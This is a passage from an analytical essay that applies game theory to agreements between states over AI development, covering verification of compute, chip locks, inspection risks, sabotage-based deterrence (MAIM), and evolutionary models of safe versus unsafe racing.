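Gan offers the model as a test of one proposal, Plan A, a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. Semafor reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the group. The group presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Gan's account, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

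The pause is deliberately temporary. The blogger hardlyworking1 reports in *Executive summary* that the plan rejects a complete and permanent halt because it would probably collapse within years or decades, and because the longer it lasted, the greater the chance that somebody would build superintelligence in secret.

Under Plan A each side declares its compute, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a data centre that trains AI has to publish basic facts such as the size of its training runs, and somebody must be able to prove that it runs the code it claims to. Each country regulates its own companies while the others check. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, gives the plan's estimate that about 99% of the relevant compute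 sits in large data centres that governments could declare. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and verification would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

If the deal breaks down, the two sides destroy the compute they have built since it began. Each could hold kill switches for the other's new chips. They could also build new data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that the other side could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war.

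Under these terms, punishment would no longer depend on the compliant state's willingness to race, as it does in Gan's game. It could also be harsher than in that game, where a discovered cheat suffers nothing worse than the race it would have faced with no agreement. If kill switches left the cheat with 0 instead of R = 1 and the other payoffs stayed the same, the window that deterrence requires would fall from 6.89 months to 4.44, and the agreement would be possible until about month 30 instead of month 18.9. But a kill switch does nothing until inspectors find the breakout, and destroying chips does not destroy a model already trained and copied elsewhere.

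Removing the new compute also matters for safety. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* calls chips that pile up during a pause "dry tinder", because they can make AI progress faster and more dangerous once it resumes. A badly managed pause could therefore leave the world worse off than before.

Another argument in the plan is that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. That is plausible while the open projects are advancing, but during a pause they stand still. In Gan's model, the follower's own research is so slow that a project with 1.7% of the leader's compute would match it. A secret project with 1% of the leader's compute would do about three-quarters as much research of its own as the follower. Cutting the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time only from 12 months to 13.5, because most of its progress comes from diffusion.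 If diffusion matters less than Gan's fitted share implies, the smuggled chips matter less too.

Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months, but in none of Gan's baseline-cost runs does the agreement stay possible for nearly that long. The closest test is a 72-month pause with slower AI progress, in which the agreement is possible until month 19.1, or month 27.8 with matched safety research. These figures do not apply directly to Plan A, because Gan freezes the leader at an earlier stage, when its AI can automate machine-learning engineering but has not reached the level of top experts. Still, they suggest that Plan A relies heavily on its kill switches, or on monitoring that costs much less than Gan assumes.

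Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that monitoring shows whether a state has violated an agreement but gives the state no reason to keep complying as technology, leaders and relative power change. Gan's model accounts for part of this objection with its upper limit on monitoring, since a state stays in the agreement only while it values the agreement more than a race. But national payoffs are fixed in the model, and a new government might have quite different ones. Vaynman, in a book on arms control between adversaries, argues that political change can also make an agreement possible, because states hedge or take calculated risks when leadership changes and social unrest create uncertainty.

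### Inspecting chips or locking them

Aarne and Petrie compare two ways of using their proposed hardware. Under a verification-based agreement, chips produce proof of what they have computed, and states retaliate if the proof is missing or shows a breach. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden computations, such as training above a set size without passing safety checks. Changing the rules would require cryptographic signatures from all or most of the member states.

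Aarne and Petrie judge an agreement by how much the first state to defect would gain. By that measure they favour verification over locked chips, although locks prevent governments from simply walking out. Under verification, a state can abandon the limits as soon as it finds out that its rival has broken them. But if one state secretly learns to unlock its chips, its rival's chips stay locked and may take a long time to free. In Gan's example, each month of delay in restarting shortens the agreement by about four months.

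They support the comparison with a small model. Mutual restraint is worth 1, winning the race is worth U, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. A race ends in catastrophe with probability d, and the first state to defect wins with probability f if there is no catastrophe. Neither state gains by defecting when

U × (1 − d) × f < 1.

The left side is T and the right side is C, so this is the condition for a trust dilemma. With U = 1.5 and d = 10%, the agreement is stable as long as the first defector's chance of winning, f, is below 74%. If winning is worth twice as much as restraint (U = 2), the limit falls to 56%. Quick detection keeps f close to one half.

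Aarne and Petrie add that a high enough risk makes restraint stable even if the first defector is certain to win. They put the threshold at 1/U, but their inequality gives 1 − 1/U. The two are equal when U is 2, but when U is 3 the risk has to exceed 67%, not 33%.

Stability in this sense does not guarantee that the states trust each other enough to cooperate. Suppose each has an even chance of winning if both defect at once. With U = 1.5 and d = 10%, a state must be at least 42% confident that its rival will hold back when f is 60%, and at least 83% confident when f is 70%. Faster detection therefore helps even when f is well below the 74% limit.

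Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a government would probably rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI, which makes defection more tempting than their model implies. They also see a danger in the verification-based agreement they prefer, because both sides would still own large amounts of unrestricted compute and could turn all of it at once to banned methods if the agreement collapsed. Locked chips would be more stable if a few hours of rule-breaking could bring decisive power, since no response would come in time, but Aarne and Petrie do not find that scenario plausible at present.

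### When inspections are themselves a threat

In Gan's model, inspections use up resources, but governments have often refused them because inspectors see too much. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models one state that may arm and another that may respond with war or its own arms build-up. Inspections make secret arming easier to detect, but they can also reveal weaknesses that would help the other side in a conflict. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep to the agreement. If each additional inspection reveals a lot of other military information, no level of openness meets both requirements. An appendix shows that the main results also hold when both states can arm.

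They treat the budget for inspections as negligible next to the cost of an arms race. They find that if inspections revealed nothing else of military value, an agreement would always be possible, no matter how tempting the breakout or how slow the response. With perfect monitoring, a cheat would be no better off than without an agreement, and keeping the agreement would save both sides the cost of arming. Since each side does strictly better under the agreement than without it, monitoring would not have to be perfect.

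Gan reaches a more pessimistic result because the model treats inspections as expensive. At the start of the pause, they use up more than half of each state's gain from cooperation, and the share rises as the window shrinks. If Plan A's estimate that inspections would add 1% or less to the cost of a data centre is roughly right, money is unlikely to prevent an agreement, and the exposure of secrets becomes the more serious obstacle. Gan acknowledges that the game leaves out this drawback of transparency.

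Coe and Vaynman trace the problem through three periods. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it continued to obstruct inspections. The office that had concealed those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and inspectors wanted to search palaces where he lived. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They made no such deal on armies and air forces, which they would have needed inspectors to monitor. Britain feared that inspections would expose its weak defences and so undermine France's faith in British protection.

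The third case shows that negotiators can redesign inspections to reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept the same terms itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles instead relied on more limited visits and a sensor at a missile factory. The sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both sides accepted that some violations might go undetected.

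AI is a mixed case by Coe and Vaynman's criteria. Very large data centres are hard to hide, but they mix civilian and military work, and they may hold a country's most valuable models and research methods as well as evidence of whether it has complied. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)*, which includes an example agreement, acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information but argues that the risk is worth taking because a race would be more dangerous.

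Leaks could also weaken an agreement in a way that neither model covers. In Gan's model, the follower catches up through diffusion, so inspections or open research that passed on the leader's methods would shorten the response window. Near the starting values, a 10% increase in the rate of diffusion shortens the catch-up time by about 0.6 months. More intrusive monitoring might therefore raise the chance of detecting a breakout but leave less time to act on it.

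Special hardware could serve the same purpose as the sensor at the missile factory. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a scheme in which narrow-purpose devices in each data centre work with a separate facility that both sides have checked. The facility would confirm compliance through computations that keep the underlying data private. According to the paper, serious efforts could make it possible to verify data centres within a few years, but detailed checks on AI in weapons would probably face severe political obstacles.

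Each side would still have to trust the devices. Aarne and Petrie cite suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and they consider a hidden flaw in physical protections even harder to spot. As one remedy, they suggest passing every computation through two security chips, one made by each bloc, and shutting the device down if the results differ. Such precautions cannot hide where the data centres are, so a declaration complete enough to satisfy inspectors would also give a rival a list of targets.

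## Enforcing restraint by threat of sabotage

Some strategists think it is useful for AI projects to be vulnerable to sabotage. If each power can find and disable the other's most dangerous project, neither has much to gain from trying to race ahead, whether or not a treaty forbids it.

Suppose a state that holds back stops its rival's breakout with probability p, and let M be the rival's payoff if it loses its project this way. The expected payoff from a breakout is then (1 − p)T + pM instead of T. With T = 5, C = 4, R = 2, M = 2 and p = 0.5, it falls from 5 to 3.5, which is less than C, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma.

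The threat also raises S, because a state that holds back while its rival races may now be able to restore mutual restraint by force. If an attack reduces the attacker's payoff by 0.5, holding back against a racing rival is worth 1.5 instead of 0. A state then needs to be 50% confident that its rival will hold back, compared with 80% if only T had changed. Once p is above 62.5%, holding back is better whatever the rival does. These figures assume that neither state sabotages the other when both are racing.

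### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call restraint enforced by the threat of sabotage mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. Katzke and Futerman count the resulting attacks among the dangers of racing, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want to make the threat of attack predictable enough to deter the race.

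For the threat of sabotage to work, each state must be able to track its rival's progress, at first through espionage and later perhaps through agreed verification. It must also be able to stop the rival's project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, consider this feasible at present because frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily, and most laboratories have weak security.

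The two sides also need to recognise the same threshold for action. The main candidate is an "intelligence recursion", in which fully autonomous AI systems do AI research and build their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja consider it the most plausible route to dominance and a plausible way to lose control.

The last requirement is control of escalation. The proposal's ladder of responses starts with covert sabotage and open cyberattacks and keeps missile strikes as a last resort. States would discuss the ladder in advance and build data centres away from cities, so that an attack need not kill civilians. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar regime and adds that each side needs sufficient visibility and ability to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of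 disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

The analogy between MAIM and nuclear deterrence has caused some confusion. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence stable, including certainty about who attacked and the ability to strike back. They conclude that MAIM does not clearly meet any of them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither attribution nor retaliation, because its purpose is to stop a project before it succeeds. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

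Sabotage can disable a data centre whether or not the attacker is identified. But the escalation ladder in "Superintelligence Strategy" is also meant to communicate, and a government hit by anonymous sabotage cannot tell which rival objects to which part of its programme. It might even mistake an ordinary accident for an attack.

### If losing the project is no punishment

The threat deters a breakout when

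p ≥ (T − C) / (T − M).

With M = 2, a one-in-three chance of failure is enough to deter a state, the same figure as for inspections. With M = 3 the chance must be one in two, and with M = 3.75 it must be four in five. If M equals C, only certain failure would deter, because a state that tried and failed would be no worse off than one that had never tried.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make essentially this objection in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A state loses its programme whether it halts the work itself or a rival destroys it, so even a credible threat might not persuade anyone to halt.

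Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even against a rival determined to continue. It can push the rival towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend time and money on protection. A rival that ignores each warning also reveals its intentions. These are reasons to expect delay, but they do not show that M is lower than C. The cost of the lost hardware and the risk of war probably do make M lower than C.

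If M were equal to C, a state could try again after every failure. If it made one attempt a year and each had a 90% chance of being stopped, a breakout would be more likely than not to succeed within seven years. Hendrycks and Khoja may find that acceptable, because they want MAIM to hold for some years until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement.

### When an attack is credible

A state's threat deters its rival only if the rival expects the state to carry it out. This can be modeled as a sequential game. The rival first decides whether to attempt a breakout, and if it does, the state decides whether to attack. An attack may stop the project, but it may also start a war.

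Game theorists solve such a game backwards, starting from the last decision. A state that does nothing gets S. If it attacks, it expects pC + (1 − p)S − K, where K is the cost of attacking, including the risk of war. It should attack if

p(C − S) > K.

In the table, C is 4 and a war costs each side 20. The attacks themselves cost 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. All these numbers are illustrative.

| Attack | Chance of stopping the project | Chance of war | K | Gain from attacking if S = 0 | Gain if S = −20 |
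|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 30% | 0.5% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Open cyberattack | 60% | 5% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 13.2 |
| Missile strike | 90% | 25% | 5.5 | −1.9 | 16.1 |

A state with S = 0 would launch a cyberattack but not missiles. That is enough to deter a rival with M = 2, whose breakout would be worth 2.2 after allowing for the risk of war. A state that considers being dominated as bad as war (S = −20) would also fire missiles.

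If that state could attack only once, it would use missiles. If it had time for a second attempt, it would gain more by starting with a cyberattack and using missiles only if that failed, for a total gain of 19.6. Escalating in steps therefore requires time for more than one attack. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could take only days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it takes months to years, and that states could agree to draw the line earlier if necessary.

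A threat of sabotage can lose credibility if the target might retaliate. With S = 0, a cyberattack is no longer worthwhile once the chance that it leads to war exceeds 11%. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They suggest that the United States could go further and commit in advance to massive retaliation against anyone who attacked its AI projects.

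Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, but they mean retaliation by the state making the threat, and this objection concerns retaliation by the state being threatened. Their better answer is that norms will change, so that governments come to see a bid for superintelligence as aggression and sabotage as self-defence. Wildeford and Delaney describe how far this is from today's norms, which treat training a model, but not bombing a data centre, as normal business.

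The target's threat has a credibility problem too, because starting a nuclear war would not bring back a destroyed project. Each side would then be trying to convince the other that it would do something ruinous, as in the game of chicken. The risk of war would also depend on how tense relations already were. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that an AI race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. A cyberattack that carried a 5% risk of war in a quiet year might carry a far higher risk during such a crisis.

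### Hardened, hidden and dispersed projects

A rival can also protect its project. Suppose it makes covert sabotage and cyberattacks a tenth as likely to work. In the table, a state with S = 0 would then do nothing, while a state with S = −20 would switch to missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, which they consider dangerously unstable.

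The danger is greatest when the rival does not know whether the other side would carry out its threat. A breakout is worth 5 to the rival if the other side is bluffing and −2.7 if it fires. The rival will therefore go ahead if it puts the chance of a strike below 13%, not counting the cost of protection. If it has misjudged the other side, the result is a missile attack and a one-in-four chance of war.

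Hendrycks and Khoja answer that building such protection takes so much time and effort that a developer would fall behind competitors. They also want states to avoid hardening that others could read as a drastic escalation. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, one defender of MAIM adds that a state could threaten to sabotage a large underground data centre while its rival was still building it. The threat would then depend on where an AI system is housed rather than what it does, which is easier to see from outside but would also catch projects with harmless aims.

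Spreading a project over several sites can make it harder or easier to sabotage. Suppose an attacker strikes every site and has a 90% chance of disabling each one, independently of the others. If any surviving site could finish the work alone, the chance of stopping the project is 66% with four sites and 35% with ten. If the attacker also has only an 80% chance of finding each site, those chances fall to 27% and 4%. But if the project needs all its sites, dispersal helps the attacker, because disabling any one of them stops the project.

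Today's largest training runs are closer to the second case, because few sites have enough chips to do the work alone. Better algorithms could change that. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its R1 model of January 2025 needed much less money and infrastructure than comparable American models, and it surprised senior officials in Washington. Spies who counted only chips and data centres would have had little warning of R1.

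### Mistaken alarms

Arnold describes two ways observation can fail. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. Or they might miss a new model architecture and respond too late.

How sure must a state be before it attacks? If d is the probability that an alarm is genuine, an attack is worthwhile when

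d > K / (p(C − S)).

For the cyberattack in the table, the threshold is 50% if S = 0 but only 8% if S = −20. So the fear of domination that makes a threat credible also makes a state willing to act on weak evidence.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is attempting a breakout, and that intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 80% of real cases and 10% of innocent ones. An alarm would be genuine only 30% of the time. A state with S = 0 would wait, while a state with S = −20 would attack and be wrong 70% of the time. A second alarm from an independent source would raise the probability to 77%, but getting one takes time, and a state that feared a sudden breakthrough might not wait.

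Mistaken attacks also weaken the reason to hold back. If a state that keeps to restraint has a probability f of losing its permitted projects to such an attack, and would then get the same M as a cheat, deterrence requires

(1 − p)(T − M) ≤ (1 − f)(C − M).

With the opening payoffs, the required chance of stopping a real breakout rises from 33% to 47% when f is 20% and to 67% when f is 50%.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics who raise premature attacks and poor visibility are really objecting to the race to superintelligence, since states would have the same fears if nobody had proposed MAIM. That is partly fair, but some parts of the proposal reduce the danger and others increase it. Transparency reduces it by making alarms more reliable. Better means of sabotage increase it by raising p, since doubling p halves the certainty a state needs before it attacks.

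The threat of sabotage depends on spying, and Arnold notes that an agent who can judge a rival's progress may also be able to steal the results. Each side therefore has reason to treat surveillance as an attack on its lead, and might respond with more secrecy or with false information that makes its programme look less advanced. The commenter who defended MAIM counts the theft of a model as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two sides. But in the contests studied by Armstrong and colleagues, a narrow gap makes the leader cut safety when enmity is high and capabilities are public.

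### When sabotage comes first

MAIM deters only if a state that holds back can expect its rival not to sabotage it. That expectation fails in the RAND paper by Root, which begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Because each side chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, it cannot use sabotage to respond to a breakout, only to weaken a competitor.

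Sabotage can be the dominant strategy even when cooperation is best for growth. Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not Root's, that each country grows by 4 if left alone. Sabotage reduces the saboteur's growth by 0.5 and the victim's by 3. Each country's payoff is its own growth minus half its rival's, because it cares about relative power as well as wealth.

| | B cooperates | B sabotages |
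|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −0.75, 3 |
| **A sabotages** | 3, −0.75 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Sabotage is dominant here, although a country that cared only about its own growth would never choose it. In general, sabotage is dominant when the weight on the rival's growth is above one-sixth, because 3 times the weight then exceeds 0.5.

The first complication Root adds to the game is "wonder weapons", destabilising new arms that an AGI breakthrough might bring. Root finds that they strengthen the incentive to compete. In the example, they would raise the weight on the rival's growth, since that growth could now become a military threat. At a weight of 0.9, sabotaging the rival gains a country 2.2 instead of 1. Above a weight of 1, both countries would prefer mutual sabotage to mutual cooperation, so they would have nothing to negotiate about.

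Repeated play also makes matters worse in Root's analysis, although it can sustain cooperation in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The reason may be that damage carries over, so a country whose AI industry is in ruins may be unable to punish the saboteur in the next round.

The possibility of preemptive strikes adds further instability, because a country that expects an attack may want to strike first. Only Root's final extension, which adds cumulative risks such as misuse, favors cooperation. In the example, cooperation becomes the dominant strategy if each act of sabotage also brings the saboteur an expected loss of more than 1 from these risks.

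*Preemption* can also mean deploying an unsafe system before the rival does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares that choice with a nuclear first strike. Let V be the value of winning, I the cost of acting, D the damage if the strike fails, and π the chance that it destroys the enemy's arsenal. Striking first is worthwhile only if

V ≥ (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With I = 1 and D = 100, V must be at least 12 if the strike has a 90% chance of success, but at least 910 if the chance is 10%. An arsenal that can survive an attack therefore deters one, and deterrence is stronger when a war would be more destructive. In the paper's AGI race, by contrast, a state that waits does nothing to reduce the chance of catastrophe, because its rival may deploy anyway, so the size of the disaster has no effect on the decision to deploy. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian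 think tank, calls this a "suicide region", in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first.

Reliable sabotage would change this result, since a state that waited could stop its rival from deploying. If sabotage were unreliable, the threat of it might make the race more dangerous, because a developer that expected an attack would have a new reason to skip its safety tests if it thought this would let it finish before the attack.

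### Making defeat less costly

Some of MAIM's critics would rather reduce the fear that makes states want to attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to protect its AI industry and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the technology takes. The strategy does not aim to win the AI race or slow it.

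Resilience raises S in the payoff table. In the trust dilemma with T = 3, C = 4 and R = 2, raising S from 0 to 1 lowers the confidence a state needs that its rival will cooperate from 67% to 50%. Resilience also makes a state less willing to attack on a doubtful alarm. For the cyberattack above, the certainty needed to justify attacking rises from 50% to 67%.

Resilience does not stop a rival from advancing, however, and it makes a threat of sabotage less believable. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary states will not accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect violations and stop them by force, and that fear of sabotage gives them a reason to build the necessary verification. A state that could live with its rival's victory would have less need for an agreement to halt and less reason to accept what it requires.

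## Computer simulations of repeated play and imitation

In the models of inspections and sabotage, governments know their payoffs and work out their best reply. Evolutionary game theory doesn't require this. It starts with a population of players who each follow a fixed strategy. They meet in pairs, play many rounds, and occasionally copy a player who is doing better. A strategy spreads if it earns more than the others in use, even if no player understands why.

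### Axelrod's tournaments

The approach owes much to two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, in which programs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Anatol Rapoport entered the simplest program, tit for tat, which won both times. It cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move.

Tit for tat never outscores its opponent. With T = 5, C = 4, R = 2 and S = 0, it gets 18 over ten rounds against a player that always races, and that player gets 23. But two tit-for-tat players get 40 each, while two players that always race get 20 each. Tit for tat therefore has the higher average score once slightly more than a tenth of the population uses it. If players copy high scorers, it then takes over.

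Tit-for-tat handles mistakes badly. If one state wrongly believes that the other has broken an agreement, it retaliates, the other retaliates in turn, and the two alternate racing, averaging 2.5 a round instead of 4. Only another mistake can end this cycle, and it may instead leave both states racing every round. In a very long game, two tit-for-tat players average 2.75, however rare their mistakes are.

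Axelrod's later work found that slightly more forgiving strategies do better when players make errors. Generous tit for tat ignores a fraction g of breaches. A rival that always races then gets gT + (1 − g)R a round, which is less than C as long as g is below two-thirds. A state therefore has to retaliate against at least one breach in three, the same fraction, (T − C)/(T − R), that inspectors have to catch. Contrite tit for tat accepts retaliation for its own accidental breach without hitting back. That helps if a laboratory broke the rules by accident, but not if the other side's intelligence was wrong, because the accused state doesn't know that it appeared to break them.

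### An AI race in which players copy success

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2020) applied the method to AI, and several later models build on it. In the paper's model, two developers compete for supremacy in some field, which takes W rounds of safe work to reach. In each round, a developer works either safely, at speed 1 and cost c, or unsafely, at a higher speed s and no cost. The two share the round's market benefit b in proportion to their speeds. The table gives one developer's payoff for a round, with b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5.

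| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Works safely** | b/2 − c = 1 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| **Works unsafely** | sb/(s + 1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2 |

Whoever finishes first also wins a prize B, and developers who finish together split it. A developer that always works unsafely has a probability p_r of a disaster that wipes out its gains, and one that works unsafely half the time has half that probability.

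Han and colleagues simulate 100 players who each use one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which is tit for tat. A player whose payoff is lower than another's by d copies that player with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where β measures how strongly success attracts imitators. With β at 0.1, a player who is 10 points behind copies 73% of the time. Players also occasionally try a strategy at random, so the population can leave any state it settles into. The result is the share of time that the population spends with each strategy.

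### The two boundaries

If the race is short, the prize is far larger than anything the players earn along the way, so b and c hardly matter. Han and colleagues count payoffs per round. Two safe developers split the prize after W rounds. Two unsafe developers split it after only W/s rounds, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p_r. In units of B/W, the payoffs for always safe and always unsafe are

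- T = s(1 − p_r)
- C = 1/2
- R = s(1 − p_r)/2
- S = 0

Both developers are better off safe when C is greater than R, which gives the lower boundary:

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

The upper boundary is the risk at which copying starts to favour safety. A new strategy has to spread from one player to the whole population. At first its users almost always meet the old strategy, and by the end they almost always meet each other, so over the whole course they meet each about equally often. Safe play spreads more easily than unsafe play if it does better against such an even mix, which means C + S > T + R, or

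p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

When unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work (s = 1.5), the boundaries are 33% and 78%. Between them, unsafe play takes over even though everyone would earn more if all played safe. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone. At s = 3, the zone runs from 67% to 89%.

| Disaster risk | T | C | R | S | Game | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | none of the usual three: racing is dominant and better for both | unsafe play |
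| 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | prisoner's dilemma | unsafe play |
| 70% | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0 | trust dilemma | unsafe play |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0 | trust dilemma | safe play |

The dilemma zone is a prisoner's dilemma below a risk of 1 − 1/(2s), or 67%, and a trust dilemma above it. At a risk of 70%, a state would still need to be 82% confident of its rival's restraint for its own restraint to be the better choice. The simulation ends in unsafe play in both games, so its results don't distinguish between them.

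Han and colleagues conclude that regulation is needed only inside the zone, since below it unsafe development leaves the developers better off. This conclusion is the least convincing part of the paper if the racers are states and the danger is a catastrophe. In the model, a developer that has a disaster loses only its winnings. If each side also lost the value of the whole prize, the zone's lower boundary would fall from 33% to 11%. Han and colleagues report that their results hold when the racers share the setback, but that test doesn't include the losses of everybody else.

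Counting payoffs per round also overstates the value of speed. A prize counts for 50% more if the winner gets it in two-thirds of the time, as though the winner could immediately start another race of the same kind. But two states competing for lasting supremacy would race only once. If they care only about who wins, T is 1 − p_r, C is 1/2 and R is (1 − p_r)/2. Mutual safety is then better for both than mutual unsafe play at any risk above zero, so there is no longer a zone in which unsafe play benefits both.

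### Why long races are different

When the prize is very distant, the payoffs in each round decide the outcome. Han and colleagues also include a chance that somebody discovers unsafe work, in which case the developer earns nothing that round. Without that chance, a safe developer earns 1 against a safe rival (C) and 0.6 against an unsafe one (S). An unsafe developer earns 2.4(1 − p_r) against a safe rival (T) and 2(1 − p_r) against an unsafe one (R), where p_r is the risk from unsafe work. Mutual safety pays more than mutual unsafe work when the risk is above 50%, and the strategy of always working safely spreads against that of always working unsafely when it is above 64%.

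In a race of a million rounds, a conditionally safe player loses only the first round to an unsafe rival. That loss is trivial, so the strategy spreads whenever mutual safety is worth more than mutual racing. In a short race, losing that round means losing the prize, and Han and colleagues find that conditionally safe play does no better there than always playing safe. In their simulations with a risk of 60%, unsafe play dominates short races, and the two safe strategies dominate long ones.

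Reciprocity, like the patience threshold, therefore depends on whether a one-round lead decides the race. Han and colleagues also find that players in some long races are too careful by the model's standards, and they suggest encouraging risk in those races. This advice again doesn't account for harm to anyone outside the race.

Most research has focused on the short race. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races and neglecting the social context of AI development. One example of the cooperation they miss is joint safety testing between laboratories. If AI supremacy turns out to be gradual and shared, the long race is the more relevant model, and tit for tat is much more likely to succeed.

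### Punishment, rewards and promises

Several follow-up papers are about how to get out of the dilemma zone. One option is for a safe developer to punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, which also slows the punisher. If punishment takes 1 off the rival's speed of 1.5 and 0.3 off the punisher's speed of 1, the punisher moves at 0.7 and overtakes the rival, which moves at 0.5. If it takes 1 off both, the punisher stops and the rival still wins.

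*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) uses the same race to study penalties and rewards. In the short race at a risk of 60%, T exceeds C by 0.1, so a fine of 0.1 for unsafe work or a reward of 0.1 for safe work is just enough to make mutual safety an equilibrium. Either would have to be 0.2 for safety to spread by copying. If the reward works, whoever offers it has to keep paying it, whereas a fine that deters unsafe work is never charged.

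Penalizing all unsafe work also suppresses it when risk is low, where the model counts it as beneficial. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) therefore lets players choose whether to promise safety. A promise takes effect only if both sides make it, and only a player who breaks it faces punishment, from the other side or an outside institution. Players can also promise and cheat, promise but leave the punishing to others, or make no promise and work as they like.

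When risk is low, players who don't sign the agreement and work unsafely take over. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, players who sign, comply and punish cheats do best. At higher risks, most players work safely without signing anything. Cheats survive in noticeable numbers only when punishing them greatly reduces the punisher's own payoff.

The promise works because signers don't play safe if the other side refuses to sign. A state that refuses therefore gets R rather than T, and in the dilemma zone R is less than C. This reasoning doesn't require a population, and it also holds in Gan's agreement game. But cheating can go unnoticed in Gan's game, while the developers in this model see each other's last move without error and can punish it in the next round.

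### From a population to two states

Washington and Beijing cannot watch a hundred other pairs of superpowers race and copy the most successful. The upper boundary of 78% comes from exactly such a process, so it needs the most care. For two strategies in a population of Z players, safe play has the advantage when

(Z − 2)C + ZS > ZT + (Z − 2)R.

When Z is large, this becomes the condition used above. The table lists the risk at which safety gains the advantage in a short race with s = 1.5.

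| Players in the population | Risk above which copying favours safety |
|---|---|
| 2 | never |
| 3 | 90% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 100 | 78% |

With two players, each can imitate only its rival. A safe state facing an unsafe rival compares its own payoff, S, with the rival's higher payoff, T, and switches to unsafe play even if both would end up worse off. Imitation between two players therefore ends in a race at any level of risk short of certain disaster.

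Two governments that reason about their payoffs can sustain mutual safety at risks below the 78% boundary. Mutual safety is an equilibrium at any risk above 67% if they count payoffs per round, or above 50% if they count only who wins. Whether they reach it depends on trust. Above 78%, a state should choose safety even if it thinks its rival has an even chance of racing.

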